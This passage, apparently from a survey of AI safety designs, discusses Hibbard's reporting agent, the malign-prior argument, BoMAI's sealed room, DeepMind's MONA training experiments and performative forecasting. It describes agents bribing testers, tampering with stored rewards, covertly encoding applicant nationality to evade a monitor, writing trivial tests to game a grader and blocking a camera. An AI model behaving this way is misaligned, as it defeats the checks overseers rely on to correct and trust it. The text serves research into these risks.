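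One intended recipient is the second agent, which acts in the world. It uses the model to simulate possible futures and has a modelled version of each person rate each future between 0 and 1. It then averages the ratings, giving extra weight to improvements in low ones, and acts to bring about futures with high averages. Hibbard has the people of the present, as modelled at the end of the history, rate the future. If the modelled people of the future rated their own lives, as in the simplest version, the agent could raise its score by altering people until they were easy to please. He also fixes the list of people in advance, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easily satisfied.

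Hibbard says he can't prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, but he argues that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction a rating close to the minimum. This argument relies on the reported model being right about people, since any mistake in it would affect the second agent's goal. The model may also be least accurate where the second agent most relies on it. The surrogates have ordinary conversations, so the history contains little evidence about what would happen if a much more powerful agent did things that no surrogate had tried.

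The surrogates are a bigger gap, because they act in the world from the first day and the proof doesn't cover them. Hibbard assumes they are safe, arguing that a surrogate that talks to just one person can't develop a model of human society and so can't pose the threat that the Omniscience AI does. This gives society some protection, but much less to the person who spends months talking to a human-level AI. The first stage is therefore safe only if engineers can make such an AI safe without learned human values, which would already solve a smaller version of the problem the design was supposed to solve.

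### Searching with a limited computer

Any practical version of the agent would need a shortcut in place of exhaustive search. Hibbard said the same of his later framework in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. He added that his book's discussion of computing techniques was "not very deep". One of the book's suggestions is to give the modelling language built-in functions for known physical, biological and social processes. A call to such a function adds to a program's length, but the function's definition doesn't, so the search favours models that use it.

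How much of the proof still applies depends on the shortcut. A program that tries random candidates for an hour and reports the best one has no more incentive to take instrumental actions than exhaustive search does, although its answers will be worse. Other methods choose each step by estimating whether it will lead to a better model later, and a step chosen for that reason is an instrumental action. A faster computer can't improve the final answer of an exhaustive search, but it can improve the answer of a search with a time limit, so the puzzle-solver's reason for obtaining a computer applies again. A method that can choose only which candidate to test next can't act on that reason, but if it can also request memory or run commands on the machine, its action set contains far more than a report.

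The equations leave out the machine itself, which draws power, gives off heat and writes to memory while it works. An exhaustive search is also unusually likely to run into bugs in the software that runs the candidate programs. If a bug let a program overwrite its own score, the search would eventually try a program that did so and select it, even though nobody intended that. Hibbard accepts the general point in his book. An agent's internal states have to exist in physical hardware, and nobody can be absolutely certain of physical events, so even a proof about those states can't guarantee what the real machine will do.

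### Running the agent again

The proof covers one run on one finished history, but people's values change and new people are born. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that designers therefore can't divide an AI's life into a learning stage and an acting stage. Hibbard had partly allowed for this in his 2012 paper, where he says the second agent should periodically learn a new model from its history so far, perhaps at every time step, and update its utility function. But the modelling then takes place inside an agent that acts, and he has no proof for that case.

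If designers rerun only the reporting agent, its later histories will include people's reactions to its earlier reports. The proof still applies to each run separately, because each history is fixed before the agent reports. But a report can affect the scores of later runs. Suppose people read the first report and start to behave more uniformly, so that the next three observations are 1, 1 and 1. The 3-bit program "always 1" then fits perfectly and scores 0.0156, 32 times the winning score in the table. The agent had no reason to bring this about. But if a company compares several modelling systems by their average score over many runs, it will tend to keep those whose reports make people more predictable.

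Potapov and Rodionov also think that Hibbard asks for too much safety in the first stage. They argue that an infant AI can't pursue a dangerous instrumental goal because it doesn't yet have an environment model that could express one. They would let the AI's values and abilities develop together. People would reward it early on so that it learned which states of the world are good, and it would later pursue those states instead of the rewards. They tried this on a simulated agent in a small world with one dangerous state. The agent's basic rewards didn't reflect the danger, so for a limited period the researchers also gave it "social" rewards. They saved the values it had learned by the end of that period and used them to guide its later behaviour. They report that the experiments show the approach is feasible.

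Their argument about infants is plausible at the very start of learning, but designers can't tell from it when the infancy is over. An AI might learn how to manipulate people before it learned values that would stop it. Potapov and Rodionov concede that they can't prove their approach safe, and appeal to the way people bring up children.

### Reasoning agents inside a short program

The report could be harmful even if the reporting agent has no motives, because the reported program might contain agents that do. This is the malign-prior argument, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made about the Solomonoff prior. That prior covers every program that a universal computer can run and gives shorter programs more weight. Xu defended the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Wyeth rejected it at first but took it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's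 malign prior argument* (2025).

The argument starts from the fact that a short program can describe an entire universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules produce very complicated patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and want to influence other universes. If they realised that someone elsewhere makes decisions by looking for short programs that fit a history, they could simulate that person's history accurately up to an important decision and then change what comes next. A program that describes the beings' universe and points to their simulation would fit the person's history as well as the true program does. A search like Hibbard's would pick that program if it was also shorter.

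The beings' program might be shorter than the true program because the true program has to specify where in the universe the observations come from. Most places, such as the inside of a star, are of no interest. The beings would simulate only decision makers, so, as Wyeth points out, their program can leave out much of this information. He finds it unclear whether this shortens the program enough to offset the added length of describing the beings' physics.

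He also lists reasons for doubt. The beings' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power to spare. Its inhabitants would have to care very much about universes they could never visit. Someone who observed no interference for a long time would also gradually learn that they were probably not in that kind of simulation. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises the problem that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can't use it themselves or simulate anyone who does.

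This last objection is weaker against Hibbard's agent, because his search is computable (Proposition 1). But a program still can't complete a search that involves running that same program, because its run would have to contain another complete run of itself. The beings would have to predict the result by reasoning about the search. Small differences in program length also matter more for Hibbard's agent, because it reports one program instead of combining the predictions of many. If a malign and an honest program fit the history equally well, a one-bit difference in length determines whether the malign one has complete control or no influence.

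Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a version of the prior with limits on program length and running time, which any real search would need. One pointed out that the total prediction error would still stay below a bound that depends on the length of the best efficient predictor. A critic replied that the time limit would exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the search might instead settle on a compact program that is itself a learning system. If that system had goals, it could predict correctly for any length of time and then make one false prediction that served them. The first commenter doubted that a learner could ever be shorter than the program it had to discover. The critic thought this would be easy in a moderately complex world.

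The critic is right about the guarantee, which limits the total error, measured in bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of only 1 in 1,000 adds about 10 bits, so a bound of 1,000 bits allows 100 such mistakes, any of which could come at a crucial moment. A learner with goals is a more realistic worry than beings in another universe, because it requires only a compact learner that fits the data well. But this doesn't show that the search would select a learner with goals.

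All of this is compatible with Proposition 2. The agent would accurately report the highest-scoring program and take no instrumental action of its own. The second agent would then ask the people modelled in that program what they wanted.

### Testing an agent inside a simulation

Hibbard's *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012) also uses the reported model as a simulated world in which people can test other agents before letting them act. The tested agent sends its actions to the model and receives simulated observations until a fixed end time. The model is partly random, so the system runs the simulation many times. Testers then explore the finished runs on an interactive map, similar to Google Earth, and calculate statistics about the simulated people's wealth and health. The simulation shows the future that the agent would create if the model were correct, which can reveal a badly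 chosen utility function even if the simulation doesn't predict the real future.

Unlike the reporting agent, the tested agent makes predictions and plans. If the model includes the fact that people have built a testing system, the agent may work out that it is inside one. Hibbard worries that it might then try to bribe the testers by writing a message in the simulated world, offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour.

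His rules aim to make this offer useless to the agent. Its utility function refers only to the simulated world, so power in the real world helps it only if it can use that power to affect the simulation. Nothing after the end time counts towards its score, and nobody looks at a run until it is over. By the time a tester reads the offer, the tester can no longer raise the agent's score, so an agent that understands this has no reason to write the message. Hibbard later argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that such an agent also has no reason to behave well just to get people to release it.

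However, the agent's behaviour changes as the end time approaches. The puzzle-solving agent obtains a faster computer when it has ten steps left, but not when it has two. A tester who watched only the last two steps would conclude that the agent never tries to obtain one. Hibbard therefore recommends setting the end time after the period that the testers care about.

Hibbard doesn't claim to have solved every problem. For example, two simulations running at once might influence each other through the human users. He thinks the greatest risk is that the testers may want to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf. He compares this to the human factor in nuclear weapons safety, and his book calls for public test results. The rules also rely on a simulation that the agent cannot leave, whereas the agents in the 2026 cases were able to leave their test environments.

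The requirement that the tested agent's goal concern only the simulation creates a further difficulty. An agent released to do useful work will need a goal that concerns the real world, but having that goal during the test would give it a reason to influence the testers. They therefore have to test one agent and release a slightly different one.

### Selecting designs over many rounds

Hibbard finds it hard to see why an agent in one run would want to affect a later run. But designers would test many agents, discard those that produced bad futures, modify the others and test again. This process can favour designs that please the testers even if no agent is trying to please them.

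Suppose a few designs happen to leave impressive messages in the simulated world. The messages come too late to benefit the agents that wrote them, but if they make testers slightly more likely to keep those designs, each new round will contain more designs that write such messages. The rule against watching a run in progress can't prevent this, because testers choose which designs to keep after the run.

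Selection also favours harm that testers fail to notice. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 designs are safe, and the testers keep all 10 and catch 95% of the harmful ones. About 50 harmful designs pass, making up five-sixths of those that remain. A second, independent test that caught 95% of these would leave only two or three, but if the testers look at the same maps and statistics again, they will probably miss the same 50. If they base the next round on the designs that passed, most of the new designs will be variations on harmful ones that are hard to detect.

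Designers can reduce this problem by reserving some tests for the final design. If the design fails, they have to reject it, because repairing it until it passed would make the reserved tests another round of selection. When a system learns its behaviour from repeated runs, training also selects that behaviour. Hibbard's argument assumes that the designer wrote the agent's utility function and knows that it refers only to the simulation. If training produced the agent's behaviour, the designer would need evidence that the agent has no other goal.

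### Estimating risk instead of proving safety

By the 2015 edition of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard had concluded that the prospects of proving ethical properties for his full proposal were "very low". A real agent can only approximate the equations, and its environment model depends on limited observations and an arbitrary choice of prior. Other agents may attack its hardware. The proposal had also grown to include eight mechanisms, and he expected something that complex to contain errors. He told MIRI that year that AI based on logical deduction might offer more hope of proof, but that he knew of no compelling demonstrations of such systems.

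To reduce the risk, he suggested that designers estimate the error in the reported model and the resulting error in the second agent's utility function, and let the second agent act only when they had enough confidence in both the model and the utility function. He also suggested that they test the second agent in simulation even if they had a proof of its safety, just as chip designers should test processors whose designs they have proved correct.

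This is a more realistic aim than proof, but some risks are much easier to estimate than others. Designers could withhold the last month of the history, let the agent build its model from the rest and check how well the model predicts that month. This test would expose a model that wrongly predicts how people usually behave, but probably not one that predicts every ordinary day correctly and is wrong only on the day of an important decision.

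## A boxed agent that cares only about the current episode

Hibbard's reporting agent has no reason to take instrumental actions because it never plans. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that does plan, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It can learn any task an operator rewards, but should eventually have no interest in power outside the room it runs in.

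### One operator in a sealed room

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. Each action is a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The conversation, called an episode, has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

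An ordinary reinforcement learner that counted all its future rewards would have a reason to seize control of whatever determines them and to stop people from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI has no such reason, because it chooses actions only to raise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's rewards.

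Suppose the puzzle-solving agent works in episodes of ten steps. It could spend one step persuading the operator to buy it a faster computer after the episode, which would raise its success rate from 0.5 to 0.9. Asking lowers its expected score in this episode from 5 to 4.5, so BoMAI doesn't ask. An agent that also counted the next episode would expect 4.5 + 9 = 13.5 if it asked and 10 if it didn't, so it would ask.

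The design needs both the room and the short horizon. Without the room, an agent that cared about only ten steps could write to someone outside in step one and have a faster computer by step three. An agent in the room that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to do something outside that would help it in those episodes. Cohen and colleagues include the operator because some tasks, such as proposing a research agenda, need a human judge, not as a safety measure.

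### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI's environment models, which Cohen and colleagues call world-models, predict rewards as well as observations. BoMAI starts with a prior weight w(ν) for every model ν and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At the start of episode i, it picks the single most probable model and follows the policy π that maximises

V(π) = E[r(i,0) + r(i,1) + … + r(i,m−1)]

Here m is the number of steps in an episode, r(i,j) is the reward at step j of episode i, and E is the average according to the chosen model. BoMAI is "myopic" only in the sense that the sum stops at the end of the episode. Like Hibbard's reporting agent, BoMAI picks the most probable program, but it uses that program to plan.

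An agent that always follows its current model may never discover better actions, and trying actions at random could be dangerous. BoMAI therefore hands some episodes to a human mentor, who chooses the actions while the agent learns from the results. It does this with probability

p = min(1, η · IG)

where η is a positive constant and IG is the information gain, the amount by which the agent expects a mentor's episode to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor.

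The mentor takes over each episode with some probability p. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, so p shrinks towards zero. The mentor might still never stop taking over. If p were 1/i in episode i, the sum of squares would be finite, but the mentor would take over about 7 times in the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 times in the first million.

The results about BoMAI's ability rest on an assumption called prior support: the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy are both among the possibilities the agent considers. BoMAI's predictions then converge on the truth, both for its own behaviour and for the mentor's. Its reward also catches up with the mentor's:

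lim inf (i → ∞) [V(BoMAI) − V(mentor)] ≥ 0, with probability 1

For any margin, however small, BoMAI does worse than the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better than the mentor, because it would learn everything it could from its observations, but they present this as speculation.

### Two models of the same reward

An agent that predicts accurately can still be unsafe. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, which somebody could change after the operator leaves. In one model, the reward might be the number the operator types, and in another, the number the memory finally holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit every past episode equally well.

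They can still recommend different actions. Suppose an honest answer would earn a reward of 0.6. The agent could instead use the episode to persuade the operator to run a program later that sets the stored reward to 1. This trick would work half the time, but the answer would be poor, and the operator would type a reward of only 0.3 for it.

| Model of the reward | Honest answer | Tampering plan |
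|---|---|---|
| The number the operator types | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The number the memory finally holds | 0.6 | 0.65 |

An agent that believed the stored-reward model would choose the tampering plan, even though it still cared only about the current episode. Further episodes without tampering can't provide evidence for one model over the other, so the agent's preference between them has to come from its prior.

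Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise memory use. Each of their models is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical description of a computer that reads and writes on tapes. During an episode, the machine predicts observations and rewards using a working tape of only ℓ cells. Between episodes, it makes no predictions but can use an unlimited tape. A model's prior weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell makes the model less probable.

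The typed-reward model can hold the outside world fixed during an episode and compute what happened there once the episode ends, when memory use isn't penalised. The stored-reward model has to compute the later tampering before it can predict the reward, so it should need more memory cells. If the typed-reward model needs 40 cells and the stored-reward model needs 50, the penalty favours the typed-reward model by a factor of about 1,000 when β is 0.5 and 10 billion when β is 0.1. Both models fit the history equally well, so Bayesian updating doesn't change this ratio.

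A machine can also store information in its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell of memory. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), therefore penalises ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of states.

### The safety theorem

In the theorem, a harmless or "benign" model is one whose predicted reward matches some real quantity that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. To match, the model must give that quantity the right probabilities for every possible sequence of actions. The typed-reward model can be benign, but the stored-reward model is not. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it plans with a benign model.

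They then make their most important assumption, which they call space requirements. It holds that any non-benign model that predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour accurately enough must use more memory during an episode than the true model μ. The theorem is:

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, every chosen model is benign) = 1

The proof combines three facts. The chosen model eventually becomes accurate about the agent's own behaviour. By assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than μ. And if β is small enough, the agent will very probably stop choosing models that need more memory than μ. For instance, if μ starts with 100 times the combined weight of all those models, there is at most a 1% chance that the agent will keep returning to them forever.

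The memory assumption rests on the intuition that modeling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modeling the room alone. This is reasonable, but the assumption is stronger than that. The true model has to be accurate for every action the agent could take, while a rival model only has to be accurate for the actions the agent actually takes. The rival could save memory by being wrong about conversations that never happen, and use the freed memory for a crude model of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that no such model is small enough to be chosen over the true one.

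They looked for evidence in the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they took the neural-network agent with the smallest memory among those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and task size by the number of variables that describe the task's state. Tasks with two to four variables needed widths of 8 to 24, and the two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600.

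This trend matches the prediction but only weakly supports the assumption. The two largest tasks involve the same walking robot on easier and harder ground, yet one task's network is four times as wide as the other's, so difficulty must matter as well as size. Several of the networks also learn which action to take without building a model of the environment. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. They suggest comparing a task with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing the room alone with the room plus the world.

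### Before the limit

The theorem shows that BoMAI will probably become unambitious at some point, but not when. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate on purpose. They expect this to happen long before the agent knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

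This is a good argument against plans to get the door open and then collect more reward. It is weaker against the tampering plan, because the agent can't learn by opening the door early whether someone could alter rewards it has already received. The agent might also learn about the outside world quite soon. Cohen and colleagues imagine an operator typing in enough data for the agent to propose new cancer treatments.

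A smaller β makes the theorem's conclusion more probable, but it can also prolong the early period. Suppose an accurate model needs 40 cells and a crude one needs 30, and each observation doubles the odds in favour of the accurate model. If the memory penalty alone sets the starting odds, the accurate model catches up after 10 observations when β is 0.5, but only after about 33 when β is 0.1. A designer also can't easily tell which β is small enough, because that depends on the unknown true model.

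### Building the room

Cohen and colleagues propose a room that they consider affordable for a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in turn, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box, all inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The computer is built into the innermost concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. He types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues put his risk well below that of a coal miner or an astronaut.

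The argument that no useful information escapes rests on three physical assumptions:

- Information can travel only by matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes.
- He can't control his emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Sound travelling through the solid support under the glass box is the hardest problem. Cohen and colleagues propose weakening it and masking the rest with random noise, but they leave the detailed engineering unsolved. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and dismiss the idea because a typical person blocks about one every few years.

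People can prove that something is impossible only according to some theory of physics, and a superintelligent agent might understand physics better than the people who built the room. The reply is that a proof with a stated physical assumption is still useful, because people can judge how likely the assumption is to be true. A person in a glass box, with the energy of one human body, very likely can't send messages by a method unknown to science. This defence is convincing, but it doesn't cover mistakes in construction or side channels in the hardware. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the computer runs a formally verified operating system and that nobody has tampered with it.

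The room may not have to be perfectly sealed. As long as the agent can get a high reward more easily by persuading the operator than by breaking out, it has little reason to look for an escape route that relies on exotic physics. The dangerous leaks are those that let events outside the room change the reward before the episode ends.

### What the operator carries out

Information stays in the room only until the door opens. The operator then leaves with whatever the agent told him, which is the purpose of the design. If BoMAI plans with a benign model, it doesn't choose its words for their effects outside the room, but they can still cause harm there. Its reward depends on convincing the operator, so it has a reason to be correct only to the extent that he can recognise a correct answer.

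Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can adjust the procedure until it works. If a solution is faulty, a team can go back in and ask for the best argument against the next proposal, to get better at judging later ones. This works if people discover the fault before it does serious damage, which is a bigger concern with a drug than with a mathematical proof.

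They take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to prevent that damage. They answer that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. They add that a global catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat it could make.

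A bribe is harder to dismiss, because the operator would want to act on it. In Hibbard's simulation tests, nobody reads a tested agent's offer until it is too late to raise the agent's score, but BoMAI's operator reads every message while he is still giving out rewards. The agent could offer him a profitable share tip or a design for a weapon, and he might give it a high reward in return and use the information later. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since the agent would be seeking the reward given inside the room and the harm outside would be a side effect.

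Cohen and colleagues describe two variants that should make the answers more reliable. In one, two agents in the room argue for opposite answers to a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards an agent for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of the conversation, the operator gives a probability for some future event. If the event happens, the score is the logarithm of that probability, so raising the operator's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.69 to −0.22. The agent assumes that its actions don't influence the events it predicts, so it expects no gain from rigging them.

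None of these agents could run on a real computer. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that long preceded practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope that designers can reuse its safety features once general intelligence becomes practical. The short horizon is easy to reuse, but the memory penalty is not, because a trained neural network has no explicit list of world-models to apply it to.

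### Short-sighted training for language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained real systems at Google DeepMind with a short horizon. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA trains each action only on its own reward, which has two parts:

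reward for action a in state s = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The immediate reward is r_I, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the puzzle example with ten steps left, ordinary training favours obtaining the computer. Under MONA, working earns an immediate reward of 0.5. An overseer who thinks the computer would be useful and acceptable might give 3.6 for obtaining it, which is the number of extra solutions expected over the last nine steps. The agent would then learn to obtain it. If the overseer doesn't want the agent to have the computer, they can give 0, and the agent would learn to keep working. The agent can still learn plans that take many steps, provided the overseer understands and approves of each step.

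Instead of a sealed room, MONA needs approval to be independent of what actually happens after the action, because otherwise later events would affect the reward again. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which variables influence which to prove that, under this condition, the agent only has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards.

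### Three training experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to encourage reward hacking. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. The experiment used 649 training problems, 500 evaluation problems and ten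 random seeds for each method. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave training something to improve. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

The loan experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. Under ordinary training, the agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the agent's performance fell sharply.

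The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the finances as healthy. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it stressed how little money was left. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the monitor probably did little to cause the hidden code.

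The third environment was a small grid world in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent earned 1 for each block and lost 0.01 at every step, so if blocking the camera with one block and then pushing in both took 15 extra steps, the agent still gained 0.85. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

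A further loan experiment shows why the barrier matters. The researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. Training was still short-sighted, but the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone because this led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision. In a related test, ordinary training first found a version of the hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later found a better one that needed more.

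These experiments are good evidence that short-sighted training can prevent a hack that emerges under ordinary training with the same rewards. They are much weaker evidence about long tasks, since both language-model environments had only two steps. A planned auction environment was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected two bidding agents to collude under ordinary training. The agents tried, sometimes signalling their limits through opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01, but never settled on collusion, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

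### The price of a short horizon

MONA discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, as well as bad ones. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the true value of continuing optimally. If approval reflects how well a particular expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better because it picks the best action at each step instead of copying the expert's. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because of the likely loss and because people could still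 detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures.

A longer horizon does not always earn an agent more reward. In one example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead pursues a better second reward and ends up with −91. A short-sighted agent may also take the first step of a reward hack because that step happens to earn a high reward by itself, then find the rest of the hack within reach. MONA therefore removes a reason to set up such hacks but can't guarantee that they never occur. A model trained with MONA may also have picked up long-term goals elsewhere in its training, whereas BoMAI's horizon is part of its definition.

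MONA doesn't address hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which gets harder as agents can do more in each step. The agent also still gains by making an action look better than it is. An overseer can ask the agent to explain why an action is a good idea before approving it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this may make single-step hacking more likely.

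## Systems that only answer questions

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. People respond to its answers, so each answer is an action with consequences. If the oracle's score depends on what happens after people respond, it can have an incentive to choose an answer for its effects. Hibbard's reporting agent avoids this incentive because its score depends only on a finished history. This is harder for a forecaster, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known.

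### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a system's forecast of whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. The higher the probability in the forecast, the more of its readers withdraw. If the system reports a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes:

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The chance of a run rises linearly from 10% when the system reports 0 to 90% when it reports 1. The only accurate report is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

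The newspaper scores the system by squared error. The system loses (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't, so its expected loss is:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Report | True probability of a run | Error of the report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The accurate report has the highest expected loss of any report. The expected loss is the sum of two parts, (p − f(p))² and f(p)(1 − f(p)). The first is the squared error of the report. The second is the loss that even a perfect forecaster would incur because the event is uncertain, and it is largest when the chance of a run is one-half. Reporting 0 instead of 0.5 raises the first part from 0 to 0.01 but lowers the second from 0.25 to 0.09.

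Reports of 0 and 1 score equally well, although 0 leaves the bank fairly safe and 1 makes its collapse very likely. A small change in the numbers can make 1 the better report. If the true probability were 0.12 + 0.8p, the expected loss would be 0.12 for a report of 0 and 0.08 for a report of 1. A system that minimised its loss would then report that a run was certain, and the chance of a run would be 92%. This would be a self-fulfilling prediction, which helps to cause what it predicts once people read it. The system could do this without any goal of harming the bank, because its score improves when the outcome is easier to predict.

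### Changing the scoring rule

Squared error is a "proper" scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. This guarantee holds only if the forecast can't affect the event. Most work on scoring rules assumes this, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

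Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without it. They call a forecast "performative" if it can influence the outcome, and a "fixed point" if it is still accurate once made, as 0.5 is in the bank example. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the best report. They also show that if f is drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that rule out some outcome completely.

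Logarithmic scoring, for example, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns probability 0 to something that then happens. In the bank example, this stops the system from reporting 0 or 1, but its best reports are about 0.04 and 0.96, which are still wrong by about 0.09.

The problem remains even when people pay little attention to the forecast. Suppose the true probability is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, where p is the reported probability, so changing the report from 0 to 1 raises the true probability by only 20 percentage points. A report of 0.25 would be accurate, but a report of about 0.167 minimizes expected squared error, and the true probability is then about 0.233. The difference of about 0.067 equals Oesterheld and colleagues' upper bound on this error. For two outcomes and squared error, that bound is the slope of f (here 0.2) times the distance between the report and 0.5.

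For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows how strongly forecasts can affect the event can choose a scoring rule under which the report with the highest expected score is as accurate as the designer likes. This is only a partial remedy, because every such rule makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for a mistake near 2/3 and a few cents for the same mistake near 1/2, and an AI trained on such a rule might be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

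To estimate how large the errors might be, the team simulated 1,000 random situations with five outcomes each and dropped 52 in which the calculation took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of them. These are toy models in which the forecast's influence is linear, so they are weak evidence of how inaccurate a forecaster of real banks would be.

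In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this. Chan's model covers only yes-or-no questions and particular kinds of influence.

### Accurate forecasts can still do harm

Another approach is to stop the system from taking its own influence into account. The newspaper publishes a forecast, observes how often runs occur, trains the system to match that frequency and publishes again. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.1 leads to a true probability of 0.18, so the second forecast is 0.18, the third is 0.244, and later forecasts approach 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several such procedures lead to fixed points without giving the forecaster a reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

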